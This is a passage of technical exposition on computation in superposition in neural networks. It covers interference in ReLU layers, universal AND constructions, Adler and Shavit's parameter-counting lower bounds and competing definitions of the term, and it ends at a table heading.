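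Adding more neurons does not fully solve the problem. Positive and negative interference cancel on average in a linear readout, but not after a ReLU, because the ReLU removes part of the negative interference. The table gives the average output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in an illustrative calculation with normally distributed interference.

| Typical interference | Neither active | One active | Both active | Rise from none to one | Rise from one to both |
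|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A linear unit would rise by the same amount both times, and no weighted sum of linear units computes an AND. Strong interference thus makes the average response almost linear. A readout can subtract the linear part and amplify the nonlinear part, but with typical interference of 3 it has to amplify it almost eightfold, and the remaining random errors grow by the same factor.

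### The universal AND with axis-aligned inputs

Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair of m features using the shared-neuron design for 45 ANDs, but with random groups of inputs. Each neuron gives each input a weight of 1 with probability p and a weight of 0 otherwise. The bias of −1 and the averaging readout stay the same.

With axis-aligned inputs, every neuron receives exact values, and errors arise only when other features in its group are also active. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each input with probability p = 0.1. Then each neuron reads about 100 inputs, and each pair of features shares about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 neurons.

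- If the pair is active and nothing else is, all ten neurons return 1, and so does their average. A third active feature is in about one of the ten groups and raises that neuron's output to 2, so the average becomes 1.1.
- If one feature of the pair is active together with an unrelated feature, about one of the ten neurons reads both and returns 1. The average is 0.1 instead of 0.
- If two unrelated features are active, each of the ten neurons reads both with a probability of only 0.01, so the average is about 0.01.

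When at least one feature of a pair is active, each additional active feature adds about 0.1 to the typical error in computing the pair's AND. With one feature of the pair and five unrelated features active, the typical error is ½. When inputs are sparser, 1,000 neurons can approximate the ANDs of 499,500 pairs, which would otherwise take one neuron each.

Pairs vary widely around these typical values. The number of neurons a pair shares has a standard deviation of about 3, and the probability that a pair shares none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.000043. About 22 of the 499,500 pairs therefore share no neurons, so their readout has nothing to average. Other pairs share so few neurons that one unrelated feature can be in half of their groups. This happens in about 0.4% of combinations of a pair with an unrelated feature, and the error is then ½ or more.

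A guarantee for every pair therefore requires more neurons, but not many more. With 5,000 neurons and the same p, the expected number of combinations with an error of ½ or more falls from about two million to 0.1. A million inputs would need about 10,000 neurons for the same result. The number of combinations grows as m³, but the probability that any one of them has an error that large falls exponentially with the number of neurons, so the number of neurons required grows only with log m.

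The published proof uses larger logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log² m/√d, so that each pair of features shares about log⁴ m neurons and all the overlaps stay close to their expected sizes. They conclude that a width of order log⁸ m/ε² makes every AND readable to within ε. The largest error in their sketch is of order log² m/√d for fixed s, so a width of order log⁴ m/ε² should be enough. For a million features, with base-2 logarithms, this reduces the logarithmic factor from about 25 billion to about 158,000.

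Neither formula applies to small layers. With natural logarithms, the prescribed connection probability for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons would be 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. A reader pointed out the same problem in a comment on *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* for 100 inputs and 100 neurons, where the probability would be 2.1.

### One readout and one neuron

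Now suppose that the layer receives 10,000 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These numbers are again only an illustration.

Each unrelated active feature adds interference of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, to a storage readout, with a random sign. This is close to the cross-talk floor, so no other code or linear readout does much better on average. Scaling the readout down would not help, because the signal would shrink in the same proportion, as Borobia and colleagues point out.

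A neuron with p = 0.1 reads 1,000 of the 10,000 features. To do this from the stored vector, it uses the sum of their 1,000 readouts as its weights. An unrelated active feature adds about 0.03 to each of these readouts, with random signs, so its total contribution is typically

√1,000 × 0.03 ≈ 1.

The length of the weight vector gives the same result. The sum of 1,000 almost perpendicular unit vectors has length √1,000, and its dot product with an unrelated unit vector in 1,000 dimensions is typically √1,000/√1,000 = 1.

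A feature in the neuron's own group also contributes 1 when active, so a single unrelated feature can shift the neuron's input as much as a feature it is meant to read. With ten unrelated features active, the error is about 0.1 for the storage readout but about 3 for the neuron, which is enough to make the neuron's average response almost linear. The Transformer Circuits Thread calls the general effect weight superposition, meaning that when features are in superposition in two layers, the weights that connect them are too.

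Smaller groups would reduce the interference but leave most pairs of features without a shared neuron. With p = 0.01, a neuron reads 100 features and picks up about 0.3 from each unrelated active one, but a pair shares only 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 neurons on average. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks trained on the universal AND, theoretical designs generally use sparse weights to limit interference at each neuron, though the study itself looks at dense circuits.

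This trade-off determines how wide the layer must be. To share any neurons, pairs need p to be at least about 1/√d. Each neuron then reads m/√d features, and its interference from one unrelated active feature is typically

√(m/√d) / √d = √(m/d^(3/2)).

For this to stay below 1, m must be less than d^(3/2), so d must exceed m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

One way around the limit is to compute fewer ANDs. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* gives each wanted pair its own random set of neurons and connects both features to that set. In the example, if each wanted pair gets ten neurons and no neuron takes input from more than about 100 features, the layer can compute about 5,000 of the nearly 50 million possible ANDs, or five times as many ANDs as it has neurons. In general, the number of ANDs can grow roughly as d², or about one for each weight in the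 layer.

### Codes and weights that avoid the problem

The calculation assumed that the feature directions have nothing to do with the neurons' groups. If a designer can choose the directions as well, the extra interference disappears. Let the direction of each feature have a 1 in the coordinates of the neurons that should read it and a 0 elsewhere. Coordinate i of the stored vector is then already the number of active features in group i, and neuron i only has to compute

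ReLU(aᵢ − 1).

The neurons behave exactly as they do with axis-aligned inputs, although 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions. The code also stores features well. A readout that averages a feature's own coordinates and subtracts the general level of activity picks up interference of about 0.03 per unrelated feature, as it would with random directions.

This freedom to choose the input code is available only at the first layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) uses it to make the first layer of its construction free of this interference. The inputs to later layers are the results of earlier computations, so the network has to produce them in a suitable code while computing them.

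Another approach is to replace the ReLU with a function that has no threshold for interference to cross. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* considers neurons that square their input, which allows readouts to form products such as (φ₁·a)(φ₂·a). If both features are active, the product is about 1. If only the first is active, it is about φ₁·φ₂, which is no larger than the interference in a storage readout. However, forming all products of the coordinates of a d-dimensional vector takes about d²/2 neurons. A thousand squaring neurons can do this for only 44 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by 0.15.

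The post left open whether ReLU layers could be as efficient. Hänni and colleagues later adapted the idea to ReLU layers with dense random weights, using their sign-based readout. Each neuron in these layers responds to every active feature, so there is no group of features to protect from interference.

This works for nearly perpendicular directions not fitted to the neurons, but the error is still larger than in storage. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 neurons and three unrelated features active, the typical calculated error is 0.24 for an AND, compared with 0.05 for a stored feature. Halving the error takes about four times the width. The strength of the AND signal also depends on how many other features are active, because their contributions flatten the average response, as shown in the table of outputs above. The theorem therefore assumes stored vectors of nearly constant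 length. If the number of active features varies, two extra layers are needed to equalise the lengths.

Some experimental evidence supports random weights. In a comment on their post, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni describe a network with 100 axis-aligned inputs and 100 neurons. Training only its readouts on top of a random first layer gave errors about as small as training both layers. They considered this weak evidence because they had not decided how small an error would count as success.

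### What the proved widths require

The paper by Hänni and colleagues contains several widths for related tasks.

| Result | Inputs | Task | Width d | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | axis-aligned | all pairwise ANDs | polylogarithmic in m, divided by ε² | s and ε fixed |
| Theorem 2 | in superposition | all pairwise ANDs | Õ(√m/ε²) | s and ε fixed; directions chosen together with the weights |
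| Corollary 4 | in superposition | all pairwise ANDs | any fixed positive power of m | exactly s features active; error Õ(1/√d) |
| Theorem 8 | in superposition | circuits with m gates per layer and polynomially many layers | Õ(m^(2/3) s²) | at most s values active in every layer; a negligible fraction of inputs may fail |

"Polylogarithmic" means that the width grows as a power of log m. In Theorems 1, 2 and 8, accuracy is expressed as an ε-linear representation of the results. Corollary 4 uses the same measure, with an ε that shrinks as the layer widens.

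For computing all pairwise ANDs in one layer, even with inputs in superposition, the abstract gives a width of m^(2/3), whereas Theorem 2 gives √m. In the appendix, the exponent 2/3 comes from the layers that clean up errors between computing steps. For fixed s, such a layer works only if the incoming interference is at most about d^(1/4)/√m. A crowded code has interference of about 1/√d, so m can be at most about d^(3/2), which means d must be at least about m^(2/3). The limit on a neuron with random groups was the same, which may be why the abstract gives this width for the one-layer task.

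The √m in Theorem 2 has weaker support. The sketch multiplies the random connections by the storage readouts, with the claim that careful tracking of the errors gives this width. The appendix presents the width as a corollary of a theorem on chosen sets of ANDs, but neither the sketch nor the appendix includes a detailed calculation. For random directions, the estimate above contradicts this width, because at d = √m the interference from one unrelated feature grows as m^(1/8) instead of staying small. The theorem is still true, because the designer can choose the directions, and the polylogarithmic width of Theorem 1 is enough when they match the neurons' groups.

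Computing all pairwise ANDs once, for a fixed number of active features, therefore does not require m^(2/3) neurons. That width is for cleaning up the results so that another layer can use them, and for letting the circuit specify which gates to compute. Shi and colleagues likewise warn against ranking the published widths, because the tasks and guarantees differ. For example, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove lower bounds in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* for networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs.

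### Errors over several layers

When computations follow one another, each layer passes its errors on to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq study many small circuits that share one large network, and they correct an earlier calculation in *Circuits in Superposition* that underestimated this growth. An inactive feature adds nothing to a stored representation, but an inactive circuit's weights remain in the network and can turn stray activity into new noise for the active circuits. These errors, the largest in the construction, appear only from the second layer on, so experiments with one computing layer miss them. The number of circuits that fit grows only with the square of the network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with width. Hänni and colleagues propose a correction layer after each computing layer. It assigns every feature a random set of neurons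 with random signs, writes 1 or −1 to them if the feature is active, and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number with a staircase function made of eight ReLUs. Rounding removes any interference below ⅓, so the errors no longer accumulate, although the new directions still overlap and the network needs twice as many layers. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. *Block structured computation in superposition* favours designs with no error, because its author is sceptical of any noise in intermediate layers. Trained models may contain some form of correction. As weak evidence, Hänni and colleagues cite the finding that small shifts in GPT-2's activations barely change its output, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report further evidence in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

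## How many neurons storage and computation need

When only a few features are active at once, a layer can store m′ features in O(log m′) dimensions. Computing m′ features can require a much wider layer. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024, revised February 2026) that certain families of tasks require at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. They also construct networks that need only O(√m′ · log m′) neurons. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(log m′), which is about 4.5 for a million features using base-2 logarithms.

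A layer with d neurons can compute at most O(d²/log d) features, but the number it can store grows exponentially with d. Adler and Shavit call this difference an exponential gap.

They study two families of tasks, both with Boolean inputs of which at most two are active:

- Pairwise ANDs: the network computes a given list of m′ ANDs, and the task fixes which AND belongs to which output.
- Permutations: the network copies m features to m outputs in a given order.

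### Counting the parameters

The lower bound follows from counting functions. The ANDs of m′ different pairs of features can be assigned to the m′ outputs in m′! orders. Each order is a different function, because when only the two features of one pair are active, exactly one output is 1, and the order determines which.

Now take a network with a fixed architecture and require that, for every order, some choice of weights makes the network compute it. Different orders then need different weights. Weights that take up B bits in total have at most 2^B settings, so

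2^B ≥ m′!, which means B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂(m′/e), with e ≈ 2.718.

Three ANDs have six possible orders, which is more than two bits can distinguish. Distinguishing the orders of a million ANDs takes about 18.5 million bits. Almost every order needs about that many, because networks with 20 fewer bits could realise only about one order in a million.

To turn bits into neurons, suppose the weights form a single d × d matrix with 8 bits per weight. The matrix holds 8d² bits, so d² must be at least 2.3 million and d at least about 1,520. With L such matrices and b bits per weight, the minimum width is

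d ≥ √( log₂(m′!) / (Lb) ).

For fixed L and b, this grows as √(m′ log m′). The argument applies to any activation function and any way of representing the inputs and outputs.

The gap between computation and storage grows exponentially, but it can be small at particular sizes. The table compares the minimum width for one 8-bit matrix with a width sufficient for storage, calculated from the earlier bound for random directions with two active features and an error of at most ½.

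| Features | Enough for storage | Minimum for computing every order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 440 | 33 |
| 1 million | 880 | 1,520 |
| 1 billion | 1,330 | 59,600 |
| 1 trillion | 1,770 | 2.2 million |

For a thousand features, the lower bound is too weak to show any gap. For a million, the two widths differ by less than a factor of two.

The bound also allows a lot of computational superposition. A layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model has about 33.6 million weights in its two matrices. At 16 bits per weight, the layer cannot realise every possible order of more than about 23 million ANDs, but this limit is still about 2,800 ANDs for each of its 8,192 neurons.

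Adler and Shavit's bound also covers networks that err on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. For this case, they keep only orders that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. Despite the errors, the network's outputs then match the intended order better than any other order in the set, so each order needs its own weights. Enough orders remain for the bound to grow as m′ log m′.

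If a network is allowed to err on 10% of a set of m′ inputs, each of which activates exactly one listed pair, the requirement for a million ANDs falls from 18.5 to 14.5 million bits. The choice of inputs matters, as Shi and colleagues point out. With 10,000 input features there are about 50 million pairs, so if the list contains a million of them, a network that always outputs 0 is correct on 98% of all inputs with two active features.

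### A construction close to the bound

Adler and Shavit construct networks in which each feature has a random set of on the order of log m′ neurons and adds 1 to each of them when active. To read a feature, one averages over its set. Each AND also has a random set of neurons, called its output channel. These neurons receive both inputs, with the usual bias of −1.

The complete step from the stored inputs a to the stored results a′ is

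a′ = ReLU( C′D′ ReLU(CDa − 1) ).

Here D reads the inputs, C sends each one to the channels of its ANDs, D′ averages over each channel, and C′ writes the results into a new code. These four matrices are large because they have a row or column for every feature, but the designer computes the products CD and C′D′ in advance, so the finished network contains only d × d matrices. Further ReLUs then round every value to exactly 0 or 1, so any number of these computations can follow one another without accumulating errors.

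Output channels work only for features that take part in few ANDs. Suppose two active features each take part in k ANDs. Each then reaches about k log m′ neurons, and the two share about k² log² m′/d of them by chance. At width d = √m′ log m′, these shared neurons outnumber the neurons in a channel once k exceeds m′^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million ANDs.

Features above this limit instead get one random set of neurons that serves all their ANDs, as in the universal AND. Such features are relatively rare, because a list of m′ ANDs has only 2m′ input slots. At most 2m′^(3/4) features can exceed the limit, or about 63,000 for a million ANDs.

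The hardest ANDs to compute are mixed ones, which combine a frequently used feature with a rarely used one. Two features that each take part in more than √m′ ANDs would together activate a large share of the neurons. The network therefore has an extra neuron that detects when two such features are active and switches off the part that computes mixed ANDs. This causes no errors because no third feature can be active, so every mixed AND is false.

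That shortcut fails with more active features, so Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network and divide the features among them at random, so that every active pair appears without the other active features in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by a factor of order s2^s log m. For s = 10 active features, s2^s is 10,240. The lower bound has no such factor, so the two bounds are close only when the number of active features is small and fixed.

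### Permutations and the noise in the weights

The same lower bound applies to permutations, which are linear and only reorder existing values, so they compute no new features in the sense used here. There are m! permutations of m features, the same count as for ANDs, because the proof for ANDs also varies only the order of the outputs. The bound therefore measures how much information it takes to specify the function, whether or not the function is nonlinear.

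An estimate of the noise shows where this cost appears in a network. Let Φ be the d × m matrix whose columns are random feature directions of length 1, and let P be the m × m permutation matrix. The d × d matrix

T = ΦPΦᵀ

reads all the features, permutes them and stores them again. Suppose only one feature is active, with value 1.

1. The readouts Φᵀ return 1 for the active feature and about ±1/√d for each of the others, close to the cross-talk floor that Borobia and colleagues use as their baseline.
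2. P moves the correct value and the m − 1 errors to their new positions.
3. Φ writes all of them back into the d dimensions.
4. A readout of the result picks up about ±1/√d of each error, or ±1/d. With random signs, m such contributions add up to about √m/d.

The noise is therefore small only when d is well above √m. For a million features, the noise is about 1 at a width of 1,000, 0.66 at 1,520 and 0.1 at 10,000. If the features were only stored, and not permuted, the noise would be 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 at these widths.

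If the noise is roughly normally distributed, a threshold of ½ should give the right answer for every readout, whichever single feature is active, once the width reaches about 4√(m ln m), or 15,000 for a million features. This estimate grows at the same rate as the lower bound and is about ten times the 1,520 found by counting. Adler and Shavit also say that this leftover noise prevents their permutation network from being narrower.

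The counting argument doesn't involve noise, but it gives the same width as the noise argument, about √m. They agree because T is a sum of m matrices, one for each feature, and each matrix links the feature's old direction to its new one. The d² weights store these m links in superposition, with interference of √m/√(d²), or √m/d. Sparsity reduces the number of neurons needed for storage because an activation vector contains only the few active features, which limits how many interfere at once. It doesn't limit interference between the links, because the weights contain all m of them on every input.

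Some permutations avoid this requirement. If P leaves every feature in place, the errors in the calculation are no longer random, and T multiplies the stored vector by about m/d, which the next layer can undo by rescaling. Any other single permutation also avoids it if the designer can choose the output code, because the designer can leave the activations unchanged and relabel the directions. The network has to compute the permutation only if the output directions are fixed before the permutation is chosen.

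### One function or a whole family

A lower bound for a family of functions does not apply to every function in it. Universal AND, for example, always computes the AND of all m(m−1)/2 pairs of inputs, so no information is needed to choose the pairs. Hänni and colleagues give a width of Õ(√m) for universal AND when the inputs are in superposition. In terms of the number of outputs, m′, this width is Õ(m′^(1/4)), well below √m′. Axis-aligned inputs need even fewer neurons.

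Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier version of this construction outperforms their lower bound. Shi and colleagues explain this better than they do: the universal AND is a single fixed function, while the bound applies to computing any function in a large family. The universal AND also has a separate readout for each pair, and these readouts identify which result is which. Adler and Shavit say that axis-aligned inputs and outputs make the problem simpler, but this cannot explain the difference, because their bound covers such inputs and outputs too.

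If the outputs can be in any order, the network still has to distinguish the pairs on its list from all others. Choosing a million of the 50 million pairs takes about 7.1 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for ordering them. The minimum width with one 8-bit matrix is then about 940. In universal AND, the list contains all 50 million pairs, so choosing them takes no bits. For lists with at most half of the possible pairs, Adler and Shavit prove that the unordered task requires at least on the order of m′ bits, even if the network makes errors on fewer than one in eight of the test inputs.

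In reply to the single-function objection, they argue that an architecture can become many different models, depending on its training data, so the bound limits what training can produce. To extend the bound to language models, they suggest considering shuffled versions of a training text with r words. If sufficiently different shufflings always produced substantially different models, the architecture would need at least on the order of r log r bits. They don't prove that this condition holds.

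The reply is convincing for architectures, but it gives no limit for a particular trained model, because the model's features could follow a regular pattern that takes few bits to describe. But much of what a language model learns is arbitrary. No simple rule determines which pairs of words form a phrase with a meaning of its own, so a layer that recognises many such phrases probably has to store something like a list of them in its weights.

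The same distinction matters for compression. Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on how far one can shrink a model by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller model to imitate it. Shi and colleagues reply that one would first have to show that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions.

### Depth and precision

Converting bits to neurons assumes a fixed number of matrices and a fixed precision. For a million ANDs, using 100 matrices instead of one would lower the minimum width from 1,520 neurons to 152. Keeping one matrix but using 32-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones would lower it to 760. If weights could have unlimited precision, the counting argument would give no lower bound on the width.

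Precision can replace width in storage as well, as a code described by Li and colleagues shows. Number the features from 1 to m, and suppose exactly two of them, i and j, are active. The layer stores the coefficients of the polynomial

p(y) = (y − i)²(y − j)².

The coefficient of y⁴ is always 1, so the other four coefficients are enough for any number of features. For any feature k, p(k) is a weighted sum of these four numbers plus the constant k⁴. It is 0 if the feature is active and at least 1 otherwise. A single threshold unit can therefore compute the AND of features k and l by checking whether p(k) + p(l) is below ½. But with a million features, the coefficients can reach 10²⁴ while the gap between true and false is only 1, so the layer would need about 80 bits of precision.

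Greater depth or precision changes only the width needed, since the weights must still take up 18.5 million bits in total. The construction does not rely on high precision. Its weights average a constant number of bits each with a suitable encoding, and need only O(log log m′) bits each in ordinary number formats. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. Shi and colleagues consider the parameter count more informative than the width for these tasks.

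### The parameters that storage needs

The figure of O(log m′) for storage counts only dimensions. To store a million features in 880 dimensions, one also needs a million feature directions with 880 coordinates each, or 880 million numbers in total. Separate readout vectors would double this. In general, the directions contain of order m′ log m′ numbers, which is also how the lower bound on bits for computation grows. The exponential gap in width is therefore not an exponential gap in the number of parameters. (One can generate random directions from a short seed, so these numbers need not contain much information, but the network still has to use them.)

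The gap also disappears if one leaves the readouts for computation out of the count, as Li and colleagues do when they give every AND its own unit. Even when m is only the fourth power of the number of active features, computing all the ANDs then takes 2.8 times as many dimensions as reading the features, and the ratio approaches 1 as inputs become sparser. The exponential gap thus depends on counting the readouts for computation but not for storage.

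It makes sense to treat storage and computation differently inside a deep network, because a feature that merely passes through a layer needs room in the activations but no readout of its own. A layer that computes must fit its inputs and outputs within the available width, and its weights must specify the computation. The construction does this with d × d matrices. Comparing widths is fair for a layer of this kind, but the comparison does not extend to the size of a whole model.

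Experiments that limit only the number of neurons don't test the bound on parameters. *Compressed Computation*, for example, trains networks on the universal AND with few neurons but plenty of parameters, and notes that the networks do not approach the theoretical limits.

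## Rival definitions of computing in superposition

In the sense used so far, a layer computes in superposition if it computes more new features than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. Other definitions exist, and a network can meet one but not another. Most compare some count with the number of neurons, but they differ in what they count and in what they require of the layers before and after.

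### Counting nonlinear functions

Hänni and colleagues describe computation in which superposition "is actively helpful for efficiently accomplishing the task", but they don't give a one-line definition. In their main results, the computed features far outnumber the neurons. Each computed feature must have a linear readout within ε of its true value on every sparse input.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, ask whether a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinear units when its inputs are sparse. In the notation used here, m′ is greater than d, all m′ functions are nonlinear, and s is small. They compare the network's loss with that of a network that computes d of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, and they set no accuracy requirement for individual functions.

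They credit this definition to four earlier works, including those of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit, but the four do not agree on it. Adler and Shavit also count linear functions, and in the 2025 note on interference weights, another of the four, no two functions share a neuron.

The absolute-value network fails the test if the test is read literally. It has 40 hidden ReLUs for 100 features, but each of its 100 outputs also has a ReLU, so it uses 140 nonlinearities to compute 100 functions. The network can pass only if the output ReLUs count as part of the readout rather than the computation.

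A linear readout avoids this problem. In the circular design that computes 100 absolute values with 40 neurons when one feature is active at a time, each output can weight its own four neurons by ⅜ and the other 36 by −⅛. If one feature is active at full strength, its output is then ¾, and every other output is ¼ or −¼. All 100 outputs are within ¼ of the correct value without an output ReLU, whereas a network without hidden ReLUs has an error of at least ½.

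### Counting output features

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features, and a network as doing so if its layers do. As before, m′ must be greater than d, but the functions no longer have to be nonlinear.

The output features come from what the paper calls a feature circuit, a list of features for every layer in which each feature is a function of a few features in the previous layer. The designer of a hand-built network knows this list, but researchers have to infer it for a trained network, so the count is only as reliable as their inference.

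A layer can share neurons among features without meeting this definition. Adler and colleagues trained a layer of 16 neurons on a formula made of eight ANDs, so each AND could have had two neurons to itself. Training instead gave the ANDs overlapping groups of neurons, and one neuron responded to four of the eight. The layer has more neurons than output features, so it does not compute in superposition by this definition. The researchers suspect that training finds overlapping groups because there are far more ways to arrange the neurons with overlap than without it.

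### Crowding the inputs, the neurons and the outputs

Adler and Shavit require "inputs, neurons, and outputs to be in superposition", so a layer's features must overlap in all three places where they can. Both m and m′ must therefore exceed d.

Their paper also contains two shorter tests, which can give opposite results. In the introduction, a model computes in superposition if it has fewer neurons than *input* features. In the section on network architecture, a layer does so if it has fewer neurons than *output* features.

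- The design that computes 45 ANDs of ten features with 30 neurons fails the input test, because 30 is more than 10, and passes the output test, because 30 is less than 45.
- A layer of 60 neurons that computes 50 ANDs, each from its own pair of 100 features, passes the input test and fails the output test. Each AND could have its own neuron.

Requiring crowding in all three places settles such cases, because both tests must then hold.

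### Small networks inside a larger one

Bushnaq and Mendel count whole computations instead of features. In *Circuits in Superposition*, they show how to pack T small networks, or circuits, each w neurons wide, into one large network d neurons wide. The circuits are in superposition if Tw is greater than d, meaning the large network has fewer neurons per layer than the circuits combined. Sparsity now means that at most s of the T circuits are in use on any one input.

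The method extends the shared-neuron design for ANDs. The large network contains several copies of every neuron in the small circuits, and each of the large network's neurons serves as a copy for many different circuits. If few circuits are in use, most copies of a given neuron have the right value, so their average is close to that value. The circuits can perform any task, and the features inside a circuit need not be sparse or even correspond to single directions.

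Without sharing, d/w circuits fit into the network. With sharing, roughly d²/(sw²) fit, up to logarithmic factors, so the number of circuits grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that a network can have more features than dimensions but cannot implement more distinct operations than it has parameters.

The post's error calculation held for one layer but not for several. One commenter got the same noise as the post for a single layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq corrected this in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, where any two circuits share at most one large neuron for each small one. Their definition, the strictest of all, requires a network to represent features in superposition and perform "more computations with them than it has neurons, across multiple layers".

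If every circuit must work on every input, the corrected limit is about d²/(s²w²) circuits, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose a network is 10,000 neurons wide and each circuit is ten neurons wide, with five circuits in use at a time. If the circuits share no neurons, 1,000 fit. The original formula gives a limit of 200,000, and the corrected one gives 40,000.

Constant factors can reduce these numbers much further. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a test of the framework with hand-coded weights, in which many small circuits rotate two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment on the post, the framework works when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. If the same threshold held in the example, only 4,000 circuits would fit, four times as many as without sharing.

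The threshold also sets a minimum width for the large network. T(w/d)² equals Tw/d times w/d, and Tw/d exceeds 1 in superposition, so w/d must be below 0.004. The large network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit for any superposition to occur. This fits the comment's remark that networks small enough for a laptop leave little room for superposition.

### Sums and products of random vectors

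Researchers in hyperdimensional computing have used the phrase "computing in superposition" for something else. Their field represents each item as a long random vector and calculates with the vectors directly. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, traces the method to Tony Plate's work of 1991. The method needs addition, coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and shuffling of the coordinates. A dot product measures how similar two vectors are.

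Suppose x has the value a and y has the value b. Choose four random vectors X, A, Y and B with 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate 1 or −1. The single vector

P = X∗A + Y∗B

stores both facts, where ∗ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. To find the value of x, multiply P by X. Since X∗X has a 1 in every coordinate, the result is

X∗P = A + X∗Y∗B.

The last term is unrelated to A. The dot product of the result with A, divided by 10,000, is about 1, with an error of around 0.01. The same calculation with any other known vector gives a value close to 0. The computation takes place in superposition in the sense that the multiplication acted on both stored facts at once.

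Kanerva and others used the method to identify 21 European languages from text. They gave each of 27 characters a random vector, multiplied shuffled copies to get a vector for every three-character sequence, and added up the results for each language. They used the sums to correctly identify the language of 97.3% of 21,000 test sentences. There are 19,683 possible three-character sequences, so a sum of this kind stores more features than it has dimensions (10,000).

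However, the program formed the products one after another, so it did not have to compute many functions with the same units at once. Multiplying by a fixed vector such as X is also linear, since it only flips the signs of some coordinates. Kanerva stresses that explicit calculation produces these vectors, whereas a deep network learns its representations in training. This usage therefore doesn't compete with the other definitions, although the same kind of product appears again below in the readouts of random layers.

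### Where the definitions differ

| | What it counts | What must be crowded | Accuracy | Must the functions be nonlinear? | Must later layers compute with the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | new Boolean features | neurons | within ε on every sparse input | yes, in their main tasks | only in the results on deep circuits |
| Bhagat and colleagues | nonlinear functions | neurons | lower loss than computing d functions perfectly | yes | no |
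| Adler and colleagues | output features | neurons | not fixed | no | no |
| Adler and Shavit | input and output features | inputs, neurons and outputs | exact after a threshold | no | no, but their construction allows it |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | computations, in the form of small circuits | inputs, neurons and outputs | error small compared with the signal | not stated | yes |

The accuracy standards matter less than the table suggests. With a threshold applied to its outputs, a layer that meets Hänni and colleagues' standard with ε below ½ also meets Adler and Shavit's. Comparing losses is different because a network can have a low average loss without computing any single function accurately.

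Whether a permutation counts as computing in superposition depends on whether the definition requires nonlinearity. Adler and Shavit include permutations because their counting argument covers them as well as ANDs. That is a good reason to study the two together, but a linear readout could already recover each value before the permutation.

Counting functions layer by layer can also be misleading. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that a large network could spread one small circuit over many layers, so a researcher looking at a single layer would see mostly half-finished results. Such a network could compute more functions than it has neurons per layer even though no single layer completes that many.

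### Objections to the early models

Hänni and colleagues object that earlier toy models either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. They make the first objection to the work of Elhage and colleagues (2022) and the second to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022), which models a small number of neurons that square their input and together approximate quadratic polynomials. They add that none of the earlier models computes on inputs in superposition.

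The objection about inputs is correct for the absolute-value network, which receives every feature on its own coordinate. Hänni and colleagues also say that all these models need features of declining importance. This is too broad, because Elhage and colleagues trained some of their storage models on equally important features.

Scherlis and colleagues were also asking something else. As Adler and Shavit describe it, their paper is about how a network should divide its limited capacity among features to minimise a loss. The capacity of a feature, in the form given by Shi and colleagues, is

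C_i = |φ_i|⁴ / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the colour code each feature has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three capacities add up to the two available dimensions. This describes how features share a space, but it doesn't say how many functions a layer can compute.

Adler and Shavit make a similar objection to the first version of universal AND, which Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni published in January 2024. They write that this model avoids some of the main difficulties because it puts only the neurons in superposition and gives each input and each output its own coordinate. They also note that errors build up across a chain of such layers.

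Their point about the outputs is doubtful, because the ANDs do overlap in the neurons' activations and only the readouts separate them. Their point about the inputs is true, but a designer can easily get around it by storing the features along directions that match the neurons' groups, as described earlier. This change only moves the start of the layer's input from the features to the weighted sums that the neurons receive. Adler and Shavit themselves allow a designer to add a step that compresses a network's inputs if they are not already compressed.

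Inputs in superposition are therefore a real difficulty only when the designer cannot choose how they are encoded, which is usually the case inside a deep network. Hänni and colleagues answered the objection as stated in August 2024, with a version of their result for input features in superposition, but their results on deep circuits answer it better.

### The definitions applied to five cases

The table covers only cases where every output meets the required accuracy and the layer has fewer neurons than outputs. "Crowded" means that the features are in superposition.

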